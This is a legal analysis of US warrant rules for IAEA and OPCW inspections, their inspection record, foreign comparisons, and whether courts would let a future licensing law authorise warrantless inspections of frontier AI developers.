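In *Barlow's*, the Supreme Court had accepted much the same two grounds for a workplace safety warrant. The chemical weapons statute requires a criminal search warrant for a challenge inspection, but under the 2006 Act the government needs only an administrative warrant, even when the IAEA suspects that a declaration is false. In 1996, Justice Department officials had wanted a similar rule for declared chemical plants. The 2006 Act also sets no annual limit on visits.

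The two grounds for a warrant do not quite match the reasons for which the IAEA can request access. Suppose a Pennsylvania company without an NRC license makes zirconium tubes and reports a small output, while foreign import records suggest that it sold twice as much. The IAEA asks the United States for an explanation, finds it unconvincing, and requests a visit, as the Protocol allows. If the owner refuses, the Commerce Department can show the import records to a judge as specific evidence. If the judge finds them too weak for probable cause, the department will struggle to use the second ground, because the IAEA chose the company because of a particular discrepancy and not under a neutral plan.

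The second ground is awkward even when the IAEA has no suspicions about a mine, because a judge will want a general plan and the Protocol forbids systematic checks. The IAEA could probably meet both requirements by choosing a few mines at random, as the OPCW does with some chemical plants.

### Entry at two hours' notice

The Act makes an exception for visits at two hours' notice or less. The government may enter without consent or a warrant in these cases, "to the extent such access is consistent with the Fourth Amendment". Congress did not specify in the text when that would be so, and in effect left the question to the courts.

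The Protocol allows such short notice only for places on the site of a nuclear plant, in connection with another inspection there, so this exception would not help the government enter the Pennsylvania tube factory. At a privately owned reactor or fuel plant, the government would probably rely on the exception for closely regulated industries, and its argument would be better than for most IAEA visits. Two hours is rarely enough time to find a judge, and someone warned the day before could move equipment out of a building. The weakest point in the government's argument is the Act's limits on the inspectors, because a company cannot predict which building they will ask to see.

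### Penalties and the nationality of inspectors

Under the U.S. Code, anyone who willfully refuses or obstructs complementary access that the Act authorizes faces a civil penalty of up to $25,000 for each violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. The Code sets the same amount for obstructing a chemical weapons inspection. A company that defied a warrant for ten days could owe up to $250,000. A company has 15 days after receiving notice of the penalty to request a hearing, and it can later appeal to a federal court.

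The responsible agency can also ask a court to order the company to comply. According to the U.S. Code, willful obstruction is also a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison. As with chemical inspections, an owner who simply refuses consent before the government has a warrant probably commits no offense.

Section 8162 of the Act also bars nationals of any country that the Secretary of State has designated as a supporter of terrorism from inspecting. The United States already had three months to reject any inspector the IAEA proposed, and it could withdraw its acceptance later, but officials must now reject these nationals. The bar applies to inspections under the Protocol "or a related safeguards agreement", so it also covers the ordinary inspections of nuclear licensees.

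Some senators also worried about the inspectors' equipment. An amendment offered in November 2006 would have replaced this section with one meant to ensure that nobody used IAEA equipment for espionage (Congressional Record, 2006). The section in the U.S. Code has no rule on equipment, but it requires the President to arrange security assessments at least every five years to make sure that inspections do not expose national security information.

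### The NRC's 2008 rule

In February 2008, President George W. Bush divided the work among several agencies by executive order. The order assigned the Commerce Department to regulate most companies outside the NRC's system and authorized it to obtain warrants for the locations it regulated. The NRC would write the rules for its own licensees and those of the Agreement States.

In December 2008, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2008) published a notice that added complementary access to the sentence in section 75.8 that says licensees "shall allow" an "NRC-approved inspection". Licensees must let inspectors take photographs, use radiation detectors, apply seals, and examine production and shipping records. Inspectors may also collect environmental samples, such as dust wiped from a surface, if the US government authorizes it.

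The NRC put a matching duty in its rules for companies that use byproduct material, which includes many radioactive isotopes. These companies must file the required information and permit the IAEA to verify it. The rule appears under the heading "Terms and conditions of licenses", so for these companies the duty is a license condition in the strict sense. Licensees with activities covered by the Protocol report each year by January 31. The Congressional Budget Office had expected the cost to nuclear companies to be minimal, partly because they already kept most of this information.

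Refusing complementary access has different consequences from refusing an ordinary inspection. Section 75.53(c) exempts violations of the parts of the rule that implement the Protocol from criminal penalties under the Atomic Energy Act, although the NRC's other sanctions still apply. The NRC did not explain the exemption, but it may have considered these penalties unnecessary because the 2006 Act had its own.

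The exemption may not cover every licensee's duty, because it applies only to Part 75 and the byproduct license condition is in Part 30. The same notice warned that willful violations of the rule would be "subject to criminal enforcement", and a prosecutor could argue that this warning still applies to the Part 30 condition.

### Can a licensee refuse?

If the IAEA gives 24 hours' notice that it wants to visit a licensed uranium mill, the owner may refuse without a reason under section 8123 of the U.S. Code but must allow the visit under section 75.8 of the NRC's regulations. The NRC cannot take away by regulation a right that Congress granted by statute, so the owner's duty is valid only if the regulation can be reconciled with the statute.

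The 2006 Act tells officials to "seek or have the consent", while the chemical weapons statute tells them to seek it. The words "or have" would add little unless officials could also rely on consent they already held. A company might give that consent in a standing agreement, and the NRC could argue that a company also gives it by accepting a license whose terms include IAEA verification. The 2006 Act also omits the chemical weapons statute's ban on making people waive constitutional rights in return for government benefits.

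But "have" may refer to an owner who agrees before anyone asks. The Act requires a separate notice for each visit, which suggests that Congress expected the owner to decide each time. Many companies held their licenses long before December 2008, when the NRC added the duty without asking them. The theory is more convincing for a company that applied for its license afterward, though it could still object that consent it had to give is not the free choice the Act describes.

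A second argument is that the two laws do different things. The 2006 Act limits how the government may enter, while the Atomic Energy Act lets the NRC set duties for its licensees and penalize them for refusing entry. The NRC listed the Atomic Energy Act, but not the 2006 Act, among its sources of authority for the rule. The executive order fits this view because it expressly gives only the Commerce Department the power to obtain warrants, which may suggest that its drafters expected NRC licensees to admit inspectors. This is weak evidence, however, because another part of the order lets the NRC and the Attorney General perform other functions needed to carry out the Act.

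The main obstacle to separating the laws is section 8122 of the U.S. Code, which requires "each instance of complementary access" in the United States to follow the Act's procedures, with no exception for licensees. If the NRC could revoke a license because its holder used the right to refuse, that right would give licensees very little protection.

The phrase "NRC-approved" in section 75.8 suggests a narrower reading, under which the NRC could approve a visit only after the owner had consented or a judge had issued a warrant, and the licensee's duty would begin then. This reading is consistent with the statute and still gives the regulation some effect, because a licensee that defied a warrant would risk its license as well as the Act's penalties. But it makes the duty imposed by "shall allow" much weaker for complementary access than for ordinary inspections, although the same sentence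 covers both.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission did not address the question in its notice, which mentions neither the owner's right to refuse nor warrants. Licensees had no formal opportunity to ask, because the Commission considered the obligations fixed by treaty or statute and skipped public comment. No court appears to have decided the point. The wording of the Act favors the licensee, at least when the two-hour exception does not apply. But a company that relied on that wording would have to defy its regulator, and could lose its license if a court accepted the Commission's argument.

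## 1980 to 2026: the inspection record, and how other countries admit the same inspectors

Nuclear companies have had few occasions to test whether they may refuse the IAEA. The United States has opened about 300 facilities to IAEA inspection, but inspectors have visited only about 20 since the safeguards agreement took effect in 1980. By December 2020 they were inspecting only one, a government plutonium store in South Carolina. OPCW inspectors have continued to enter private American plants, for which they need the owner's consent or a warrant.

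### Eligible, selected and inspected

Most of the plants on the Eligible Facilities List belong to private companies or utilities. The NRC's part of the list, *U.S. Facilities Eligible for IAEA Safeguards* (2018), is 43 pages long and starts with an ordinary power reactor in Arkansas. White-Horton and Lane's *IAEA Domestic Inspections in the US* reports that, as of 2017, about 250 of the listed facilities had NRC licenses and 29 belonged to the Department of Energy.

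The IAEA does not publish the number of inspections it conducts in the five nuclear weapon states, as Hiroshima for Peace points out, so the figures come from American records. White-Horton and Lane used a database that Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a government laboratory in Tennessee, helps to run:

| Period | Places inspected | Inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 1981 to 1990 | Six nuclear power stations, six fuel plants, a storage site and an enrichment plant | 209 |
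| 1994 to 2017 | Five sites with material no longer needed for weapons | More than 600 |
| 2014 and 2015 | Urenco USA, an enrichment plant in New Mexico | 2 |

These add up to more than 800, although White-Horton and Lane give the total only as somewhere between 700 and 1,000.

In the 1980s, inspectors mostly visited the commercial plants for which the NRC had written Part 75. After 1994, they spent most of their time on surplus plutonium and highly enriched uranium that the Department of Energy had offered for inspection. The government owned four of the five sites involved. The company BWXT owned the fifth, in Lynchburg, Virginia, where it finished diluting 50 metric tons of highly enriched uranium in 2006.

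The NRC's counts differ slightly. *NRC's Role in Implementing International Safeguards* lists 13 licensed facilities that the IAEA inspected between 1980 and 2005: six power reactors, five fuel plants and two projects to dilute highly enriched uranium. *Implementing IAEA Safeguards*, another NRC page, puts the number since 1980 at 12 and says the IAEA has selected no facilities for inspection since 2010.

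That last statement seems to conflict with the two inspections at Urenco. The IAEA probably chose Urenco only for accounting reports and sent inspectors to check the company's description of the plant. In that case, the NRC would not count Urenco as selected for inspection, but the Oak Ridge database would still record two visits.

In 2020, four licensed plants were sending accounting data to the IAEA without being under regular inspection. Hanks, in *IAEA Safeguards at United States Commercial Nuclear Facilities and Locations*, names them as Urenco and three fuel plants that the IAEA had selected around the 1980s. One of the three was the Westinghouse plant in Columbia, South Carolina, whose managers had argued with the NRC in 1979 over how inspectors should divide up their building. The documents for these plants had become inconsistent over the years, and the NRC had to make what Hanks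 calls a significant effort to revise them. It also held workshops at the plants in 2014 and 2015, with a mock visit to check plant information.

The IAEA inspects so little in the United States because it has little reason to spend much of its budget on a country that already has nuclear weapons. According to the NRC, it usually picks plants that trade internationally, plants where it can improve methods for use in other countries, or plants that the US government has asked it to inspect. It discusses each choice with the government beforehand.

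The other nuclear weapon states have similarly few facilities under IAEA safeguards. For 2019, Hiroshima for Peace lists one each in the United States and Russia, and three each in China, France and Britain.

A separate agreement covers Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands, because the United States accepted obligations there under the treaty that bans nuclear weapons in Latin America. A revised protocol took effect in 2018 and allowed inspections of places with even small amounts of nuclear material, including depleted uranium used as radiation shielding. White-Horton and Lane expected the protocol to apply to 25 license holders, but PolicyRisk reports a later NRC estimate of about six.

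### Visits under the Additional Protocol

American agencies publish much more about the declarations they send to the IAEA under the Additional Protocol than about the visits that may follow, which the protocol calls complementary access. In its *FY 2022 Annual Report*, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office responsible for companies outside the NRC's system, counted 257 changes and new activities in that year's declaration. It also reported 479 exports of nuclear equipment and materials, but did not mention any complementary access.

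The NRC's *Additional Protocol*, a page of answers for companies, describes the procedure for a visit but does not give the number of visits either. The IAEA could have made a handful of visits that these documents do not mention, so they do not prove that it never used the right.

The same NRC page says that all facilities reporting under the Protocol "are required to permit" access by the inspectors and their American escorts. It does not mention the 2006 Act, which lets an owner refuse until a judge issues a warrant. The statement covers every company that files a report, including factories that need no nuclear license. A manager who relied on it would probably let the inspectors in without knowing that the owner could insist on a warrant.

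### OPCW inspections of American industry

The OPCW completed its first inspection of an American industrial site in May 2000. By February 2006 it had carried out 67, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006), a review of the first five years. The total reached 100 in November 2008, an average of about one inspection a month, and the Bureau announced the milestone in *BIS Hosts Ceremony Marking Completion of 100 Industry Inspections* (2008).

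Inspections resumed in fiscal year 2022 after the COVID-19 pandemic interrupted them, and American companies received ten that year. A 2025 Commerce Department filing, *Supporting Statement for Chemical Weapons Convention Declaration and Report Handbook and Forms*, bases its cost estimates on 21 inspections in one unspecified year. The OPCW (2025) reports that it inspected 200 industrial sites worldwide in 2024.

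A typical plant's chance of receiving inspectors in a given year is small. In 2006 more than 640 American sites had to file declarations and 97 percent were open to inspection, so a rate of 12 visits a year would reach about one site in 50. The chance was much higher for plants with Schedule 2 chemicals, the key ingredients of chemical weapons. Almost all the inspections in 2000 were first visits to such plants, and by 2006 the OPCW had visited every one that was open to inspection. It then turned to less sensitive plants. In 2024, 137 of its 200 industry inspections worldwide were at plants that make unlisted organic chemicals.

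The 1998 Act limits some warrants once the country has had 20 routine inspections in a calendar year. If all 21 inspections took place in one calendar year and the last was at a Schedule 3 plant, then on a literal reading of the Act the government could not have forced an unwilling owner to admit the inspectors. The 21 inspections could still have complied with the treaty, because its limit of 20 applies only to Schedule 3 plants and makers of unlisted organic chemicals, and at least one of the 21 was at a Schedule 2 plant.

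### What an inspection costs

Companies must report their inspection costs to the Bureau within 90 days. In 2006 the average was about $24,000, 55 percent less than the Bureau had predicted in 1999. In the 2025 filing the average was $11,928, and the government spent another $24,731 per inspection on escorts, travel and equipment.

Part of the decline probably comes from the change in the kinds of plants the OPCW visits. An inspection of a Schedule 2 plant may take four or five days, while an inspection of a plant that makes unlisted organic chemicals usually takes two. The Bureau also credits better preparation. By 2006 it had made 81 visits to help companies get ready. It was also planning at that time to cut one or two people from the American escort team, which typically had six to eight members plus an FBI agent.

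The filing also estimates that each inspection takes 577 hours of a company's time. At the hourly wage used elsewhere in the filing, that would cost more than $32,000, nearly three times the average that companies reported. The estimate of hours is based at least partly on mock inspections held before the rules took effect, so the reported average is probably the better guide. That average leaves out indirect costs, such as the profitable work employees could otherwise have done.

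Trade secrets were the other main worry in the 1990s. When the Bureau announced the hundredth inspection, it said that no loss of confidential business information had been reported. That is encouraging, but a company might never discover that an inspector had remembered a useful detail, or might not want to report it.

### Refusals and warrants

Neither the 2006 review nor the 2025 filing reports that a company refused consent or that the government sought a warrant, but neither states that this never happened. The filing mentions administrative warrants only as one of the tasks that federal employees, not company staff, must perform. Congress receives a yearly report on the inspections in classified and unclassified versions. The U.S. Code's *Annual report on inspections* section requires it to cover the number of inspections, their costs and any inspectors the United States barred.

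Refusals seem to have been rare. The Bureau wrote in 2006 that it had been "able to fully demonstrate U.S. compliance" at every site inspected so far, which would have been difficult if owners had kept inspectors out. The disputes it describes from the first eighteen months were between the American escorts and the OPCW teams, over how much access the treaty required. They settled them with fuller tours of the sites and clearer rules on where a declared plant begins and ends.

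One reason to cooperate is that a routine inspection requires fairly little of a company. The Bureau's *Lessons learned from industry inspections* describes an opening briefing by the company, normally followed by a drive around the site on a route that the company and the escorts have planned to avoid sensitive areas. The inspectors then look for signs of warfare agents, such as decontamination equipment or unusually heavy security, and the company can explain any that have an innocent reason.

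The inspectors also check the records. At a Schedule 2 plant, they compare the opening stock and production with transfers and the closing stock, for the three previous years and the current one. At other plants, spot checks of production logs, maintenance records or utility bills are usually enough. The records stay at the plant unless the company agrees otherwise. The American escorts decide which areas the inspectors may enter, so a company can often protect a process without refusing the visit.

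By 2025, the United States and the OPCW had approved only two facility agreements for American facilities, so these agreements can't have done much to encourage consent, although the Justice Department had expected them to. Companies seem to have relied instead on the Bureau's preparation visits and guidance.

That guidance may also have discouraged refusals. *Lessons learned* tells companies that the regulations require them "to provide access for on-site inspections" and does not mention the right to withhold consent. The threat of a warrant probably matters too. A judge must grant one quickly if the government's papers are in order, so a company that refuses gains only a short delay. The effect of this threat cannot be separated from the effects of goodwill and modest demands using the published figures. They show that the warrant model can produce regular inspections when companies cooperate,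 but they are little evidence of how well it would work if an industry resisted.

The nuclear record has the same limitation. Neither the NRC nor White-Horton and Lane describe a licensee turning inspectors away, but the IAEA has asked very few licensees to admit inspectors since the 1980s, and those companies could have lost their licenses for refusing.

### No challenge inspections

No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). The American rule that requires a criminal search warrant for such an inspection therefore went unused in the treaty's first 28 years. Nobody knows whether Stockton was right that accusers would hesitate to share intelligence with a judge, or whether the government could get a warrant before the evidence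 disappeared.

Governments have preferred other procedures when they suspected the use of chemical weapons. The OPCW has sent special missions to Syria, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine, Germany and Britain under separate decisions or requests for help. A mission invited by the host government doesn't need the power to enter a country that objects, and no member has to formally accuse another.

Challenge inspections would also face practical obstacles outside the United States. As of May 2025, 51 member countries had not told the OPCW where its inspectors should enter, and 107 had not told it which radio frequencies they could use. These gaps could cause delays that undermine a short-notice inspection before the inspectors reach the site.

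### Canada, Britain and Euratom

Canada, Britain and the countries of the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) admit inspectors under the same treaties or closely related ones. Their laws help show which US requirements come from the treaties and which the United States added.

Under Canada's Nuclear Safety and Control Act of 1997, a company needs a license from the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission to operate a nuclear facility, and the Commission can attach conditions. The regulations oblige every licensee to take all necessary measures to help Canada comply with its safeguards agreements, and the license for each major plant requires a safeguards program that includes access for IAEA inspectors. These requirements are close to those of Part 75, but Canada has no list of eligible plants from which the government can remove a facility, because it has no nuclear weapons and has accepted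 safeguards on all of its nuclear material.

Britain admits OPCW inspectors to chemical plants under its Chemical Weapons Act 1996. A minister can authorize a team to enter a particular area and do whatever the treaty's verification rules allow there. The authorization identifies the area, the type of inspection and the inspectors. The owner can ask to see a copy, but no judge has to approve the authorization. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero administers the Act and must report on it to Parliament every year. Its latest report is the *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*.

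The minister's authorization covers both routine and challenge inspections. Police officers may use reasonable force to help the team get in, and anyone who obstructs the inspectors commits an offense. The Act bars any court challenge to the authorization until the inspection is over. British officials need a magistrate's warrant to search premises for evidence of a crime under the Act, but not for an international inspection. The United States requires the same kind of warrant for a challenge inspection as for a police search.

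Euratom goes further than either country, because its inspectors work for the European Commission rather than a national government. The Euratom Treaty of 1957 applies directly to companies in the member states. Article 81 gives Commission inspectors access at all times to the places, data and people they need to check nuclear material. The member state may send officials with the inspectors, but those officials may not delay them. IAEA inspectors work alongside the Commission inspectors under separate agreements.

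If a company or government resists an inspection, the Commission applies to the President of the Court of Justice of the European Union, who must decide within three days whether to order it. When delay would be dangerous, the Commission can issue the order itself and seek the President's approval afterward. The national authorities must then make sure the inspectors get in. Under Article 83, the Commission can punish a company that breaks the safeguards rules, with penalties ranging from a warning to the withdrawal of its nuclear material. It can also put the company under outside management for up to four months, if the member state agrees on who will run it.

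| Inspection | Who can require entry if the owner objects |
|---|---|
| IAEA at a US nuclear licensee (ordinary safeguards) | The NRC, through its rules, orders and licenses |
| IAEA at a Canadian nuclear licensee | The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, through its rules and licenses |
| OPCW routine inspection in the United States | A federal judge, by administrative warrant |
| OPCW challenge inspection in the United States | A federal judge, by criminal search warrant |
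| OPCW inspection in Britain, routine or challenge | A government minister |
| Commission inspection under Euratom | The President of the EU's Court of Justice, or the Commission first in an emergency |

### What the United States chose

The British law shows that the Chemical Weapons Convention does not require a judge's warrant, but Congress may still have needed to require one. British courts cannot strike down an act of Parliament, whereas American courts would test the law against the Fourth Amendment, so requiring some kind of warrant for unwilling owners was the safe choice.

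The Constitution does less to justify the other American additions: the requirement of a criminal search warrant for every challenge inspection, the ban on sending samples abroad and the President's power to refuse an inspection. The Senate and Congress chose these terms for political and security reasons.

The ban on exporting samples has mattered little so far, because inspectors seldom take any at industrial plants. By early 2006 they had done so only twice worldwide, both times outside the United States and at the host government's request. The data behind the 2025 *Supporting Statement* include one inspection in the United States with sampling, at a Schedule 2 plant. The filing does not mention a dispute over where the samples were analyzed.

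The United States excludes national security activities from nuclear safeguards, and the Euratom Treaty similarly exempts material that member states are processing or storing for defense. Despite the American exclusion, 133 countries had brought the Additional Protocol into force by 2018. Many did so before the United States did in 2009, so the American example cannot have been the only reason for the protocol's wide adoption.

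The power to refuse a chemical inspection is more unusual, since the other members of the Convention never agreed to it. It is unclear how far other governments have copied it or protested against it. No challenge inspections have taken place, so they have had little reason to confront the United States over a refusal. But the power fitted awkwardly with American diplomacy. In 2006 only 35 percent of the Convention's members had adopted all the laws and administrative measures it requires, and the United States was leading a campaign to get the rest to do so. Any government that wanted to reserve a similar power could point to the American statute.

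## 2014 to 2026: would courts treat AI development as a closely regulated industry?

The Supreme Court has come closest to ruling on chemical weapons inspections in *Bond v. United States* (2014), which concerned the criminal part of the 1998 Act. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, had spread irritant chemicals on the car door, mailbox and doorknob of a woman who was pregnant by Bond's husband. The woman burned her thumb and rinsed it with water. Federal prosecutors charged Bond with using a chemical weapon.

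All nine justices voted to reverse the conviction. Six read the statute narrowly, because Congress had not clearly indicated that it meant to make a local assault a chemical weapons crime. The other three thought the statute covered Bond but that Congress had no power to go so far. The majority therefore left open whether a treaty can give Congress powers it would otherwise lack, as the Court suggested in a 1920 decision on migratory birds. It also had no reason to discuss inspections or the Fourth Amendment.

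The open question about treaties matters little for AI, because developers sell across state lines and Congress can regulate that trade without a treaty. *Bond* is more useful as a warning to drafters that judges may read a vague treaty statute narrowly. Even a clear statute that let inspectors enter AI companies without a warrant would probably depend on the warrant exception for closely regulated industries.

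### The hotel registers of Los Angeles

A Los Angeles ordinance required hotels to keep records of their guests and show them to any police officer on demand. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2015) struck it down by five votes to four. A hotel owner who doubted a demand was proper could contest it only by refusing and risking arrest. The majority held that the owner must have an opportunity for "precompliance review", in which a neutral decision-maker examines the demand before the owner faces any penalty.

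The city replied that hotels were closely regulated, so the stricter rule did not apply. The majority noted that the Court had recognized only four such industries: liquor, firearms, mining and junkyards. It refused to add hotels, which posed no comparable "clear and significant risk to the public welfare". Hotels needed licenses, collected taxes, posted their rates and met sanitary standards, but so many other businesses face similar rules that counting these as enough would extend the exception to nearly every business.

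Little, writing on SCOTUSblog, thought the Court had apparently limited the exception for closely regulated industries to those that are "intrinsically dangerous". Stanford Law School's *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) suggests that readers may find the older reasoning based on reduced privacy "tautological".

Even if the exception does not cover AI developers, Congress could, under *Patel*, require them to hand over training records or computing logs without a warrant, as long as they could first ask a judge to narrow or cancel the demand. Entering the building is harder, because the rule in *See v. Seattle* still applies.

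### A kennel in Kansas

Federal appeals courts, called circuits, have disagreed about how much *Patel* changed. According to the Tenth Circuit's *Johnson v. Smith* (2024), three circuits treat an industry's danger as one factor among several, while the Eighth Circuit seems to require that the industry be dangerous.

Scott Johnson boarded and trained bird dogs at his home in Kansas. State law allowed inspectors to visit licensed kennels without notice or a warrant, and treated acceptance of a license as conclusive consent. Johnson and his wife sued, and a trial judge dismissed the case. The Tenth Circuit revived their Fourth Amendment claim and sent it back for more evidence. To decide whether an industry is closely regulated, it looked at four things:

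- the history of warrantless inspections in the industry;
- how extensive and intrusive the regulations are;
- whether other jurisdictions regulate the industry in a similar way;
- whether the industry would threaten the public if nobody regulated it.

Only the second favored Kansas, which had detailed rules on housing, feeding and cleaning. The state had inspected this type of kennel for just 33 years, and nothing before the court showed that dog training was dangerous. The judges found only nine states that allowed unannounced, warrantless inspections of boarding or training kennels for reasons other than a first license or a complaint. When the Supreme Court upheld New York's junkyard inspections in *Burger*, 38 states had similar laws.

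The Tenth Circuit also asked Kansas for proof that inspectors could not do their job if they had to get warrants. Kansas needed evidence from practice, such as frequent refusals, and not just the possibility that an owner might hide a violation while officials sought a warrant. In an earlier case about precious metals dealers, the Sixth Circuit had found warrantless inspections of all their records unnecessary, after a state official testified that only one dealer in three years had refused a request.

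### Lobster boats

Maine requires lobster fishers with federal permits to carry a satellite tracker on their boats. According to the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Brief in Opposition*, the device records the boat's position once a minute while it is moving, even on pleasure trips, and once every six hours at its mooring. Frank Thompson, a lobsterman, argued that the tracking was an unreasonable search.

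In November 2025 the First Circuit upheld the rule in *Thompson v. Wilson*. Its opinion, reprinted in the *Thompson Appendix* (2026), rests partly on concessions by both sides. Maine conceded that the tracking was a search, and the lobstermen conceded in the trial court that their industry was closely regulated. Thompson tried to withdraw that second concession on appeal, but the judges refused. They expressly left open whether *Patel* had changed the test for closely regulated status.

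Thompson also argued that minute-by-minute tracking was not "necessary", as *Burger* requires, because Maine could track boats less often or only in federal waters. The First Circuit answered that the government must show a need to search without a warrant, but does not have to choose the least intrusive method, only one that reasonably serves its interest. The court thought the trackers left officials little room for abuse, since they recorded only time and position and applied equally to every permit holder.

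The ruling matters for AI because verification might combine occasional visits with instruments that report continuously from a data center. The Cato Institute's *Thompson v. Wilson* warns that any agency could now copy Maine's approach in any industry that courts call closely regulated. The Manhattan Institute's *Thompson v Wilson*, a brief supporting Thompson, argues that *Burger* allows "warrantless inspections, not warrantless surveillance". That is a fair reading of the older cases, which all involved temporary visits.

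The Supreme Court declined to hear Thompson's appeal on October 5, 2026, as ABC News' *Supreme Court declines to hear case of a lobster fisherman* (2026) reported. Such a refusal sets no precedent and does not mean that the justices agree with the ruling. They may have thought the case unsuitable because Maine had told them that Thompson had never made his main argument, about trespass on private property, in the First Circuit.

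In 2023 the Fifth Circuit ruled against a similar tracking requirement for charter boats, which take paying customers out to fish. Unlike the lobstermen, the charter captains had disputed that their industry was closely regulated. The court held that charter fishing was a separate industry from commercial fishing and warned against defining an industry too broadly.

### Gun dealers and cannabis shops

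California requires licensed gun dealers to record video and sound in their shops 24 hours a day and keep the recordings for a year. A group of dealers argued that the state searched them whenever the cameras ran. The Ninth Circuit rejected this argument in *Richards v. Newsom* (August 27, 2026), reasoning that dealers install and own the equipment and that no search takes place until the state gets access to a recording.

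The Ninth Circuit added that the California law would satisfy *Burger* on its face even if it authorized inspections, although the law does not limit inspections to business hours. One judge dissented in part, because he thought the law gave inspectors unlimited discretion over dealers who work from home.

By the same reasoning, Congress could require AI developers to log their training runs and keep the logs on their own premises. The Fourth Amendment question would arise only when an inspector asked to read them. Instruments that sent data straight to an inspectorate would be more like the lobster trackers.

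Cannabis is the best recent example of a new industry. New York legalized recreational sales only in March 2021. In January 2025 a trial judge stopped warrantless inspections of a group of licensed hemp shops that inspectors suspected of selling stronger cannabis. The New York Appellate Division reversed that order in June 2026 in *Super Smoke N Save LLC v New York State Cannabis Control Bd*. It found that the rules placed enough limits on inspections, since they list the items inspectors may examine and punish shops that don't cooperate with penalties, not forced entry.

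The shops did "not seriously dispute" that cannabis is closely regulated, so the court did not have to explain how an industry could become so in five years. Their lawyer told Bloomberg Law that the ruling "gets the doctrine backwards" by letting the government use the exception for criminal enforcement (*NYC Sheriff Can Again Conduct Warrantless Hemp Shop Searches*, 2026).

Governments won all three of these recent cases, on lobster boats, guns and cannabis, but no court had to decide whether a new industry was closely regulated. The Supreme Court had settled the point for guns in 1972, and the other two businesses conceded it or barely contested it. An AI developer with good lawyers would certainly contest it, as owners of hotels, charter boats and kennels did, and in those cases the government lost or had to go back and find more evidence.

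### The case for and against AI

No court appears to have decided whether AI development is a closely regulated industry, but under the law as of December 2026 it almost certainly is not. Officials have no tradition of inspecting software companies without warrants. Most of the rules a developer must follow, such as those on tax, employment and privacy, also apply to other businesses. The few American laws written specifically for advanced AI mainly require disclosure and reporting, which would not lead a developer to expect inspections.

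The answer could change if Congress passed a detailed licensing law. The government's best argument would then be that AI development is dangerous. In *Johnson* the Tenth Circuit repeated the point from *Dewey* that a dangerous new industry, such as nuclear power, can count as closely regulated without a long history of regulation. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The government could cite that statement if their companies argued that the business poses no clear and significant risk.

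This argument might even persuade some critics of the exception. Woislaw (2025), in *Court rules cannabis inspections violated Fourth Amendment*, complains that lower courts have stretched it to cover convenience stores and barbershops. Woislaw would allow warrantless searches only of businesses that were subject to them in 1791 and of inherently dangerous businesses with no historical counterpart, "like a munitions factory". A company training the most capable AI models could plausibly fall into the second group.

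The developer would reply that a mine or reactor is dangerous where it stands, while most harm from an AI model occurs elsewhere and depends on what people do with it. Guns and stolen car parts also cause harm away from the shop, which weakens this reply. A better reply is that most AI development is harmless. Thousands of companies build or adapt models to translate documents or sort invoices, and the Fifth Circuit's warning about broad definitions would apply to any law that treated them all as one industry. Congress could meet this objection by covering only models above a certain level of computing power or capability.

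The developer could also argue that inspectors would find much more private material at an AI company than at a quarry. The company's computers hold source code, staff messages and perhaps millions of customers' conversations, so a judge may be less willing to assume that it has given up its privacy.

### Whether a licensing law could create the status

If Congress could make an industry closely regulated just by ordering inspections, the exception would have no limit. In *Patel*, Los Angeles did not argue that its own ordinance made hotels closely regulated, and the majority called this wise. The Tenth Circuit concluded that an inspection clause cannot justify itself. It quoted the Third Circuit, which doubted that the government could lower a company's expectation of privacy "by simply mandating those inspections", particularly in an industry that existed long before the law.

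However, the other rules in a licensing law can help show that an industry is closely regulated. Suppose Congress required a license to train the largest models, set security standards, made developers keep records and report accidents, punished violations as crimes, and provided for two inspections a year. A court that followed *Johnson* would at first ignore the inspections and ask whether the other rules would make a developer expect them. They might well, because they would be specific to one small industry and hard to enforce from a distance.

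The law's newness would be a problem in its early years. New York's junkyard law was also recent, but in *Burger* the Court could connect it to much older rules for junk dealers, and AI has no comparable older rules. The leading developers would also have been in business before the law passed. That situation troubled the Third Circuit, although the quarry owners in *Dewey* made a similar point and lost.

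The government would then have to satisfy *Burger*'s three conditions. It could easily show a substantial interest in preventing a catastrophe, but would have more difficulty showing that inspectors could not work with warrants. A developer can delete a file or move a model to another data center within minutes, which makes surprise valuable, but a judge can issue a warrant without telling the company. The dissent in *Patel* worried about the burden of getting warrants for many hotels. Few companies train the most capable models, so that burden would be light. A new inspectorate also could not show a court like the Tenth Circuit a record of refusals.

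The necessity argument is stronger for continuous monitoring, because officials cannot get a new warrant for every minute of data. *Thompson* supports the government on this point, but only in the First Circuit and only if AI is already a closely regulated industry.

Congress could meet the last condition, an adequate substitute for a warrant, by drafting the law carefully. Los Angeles failed it because any officer could choose any hotel at any time. Kansas probably met it because inspectors had to return within 15 to 24 months to a kennel that had passed its last three inspections, and within 3 to 12 months to one that had failed either of its last two. An AI law could likewise tie the frequency of visits to a company's record.

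Together, the cases suggest that a court would probably accept warrantless inspections under a narrow, detailed law that covered only the most capable models, once the law had been in force for some years. Before then, the result could depend on which circuit heard the case.

### Making a license depend on consent

Congress might try to avoid the question by requiring every developer to agree to inspections when it applies for a license. New York does this with cannabis retailers, and Kansas did it with kennels. The objection is that the government may not require applicants to give up a constitutional right to get a license if it could not take that right away directly. Lawyers call this the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions.

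In *Johnson*, the kennel owners argued that Kansas could not require them to consent to inspections as a condition of their license. The state answered only that its inspections did not violate the Fourth Amendment, so the Tenth Circuit revived this claim along with their other one. A license holder gives up nothing by agreeing to an inspection that would be reasonable without consent. If the inspection would be unreasonable without it, the government needs another reason to treat the consent as valid. In a case like *Johnson*, a consent clause therefore gives the government little protection beyond notifying the company.

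The Pacific Legal Foundation's *Petitioner’s Reply Brief*, filed for Thompson, warned that if the government can attach constant surveillance to a fishing license, it can attach it to permission to run almost any business. A developer would add that it has no real choice about accepting such a condition, because a company that cannot train models has nothing to sell.

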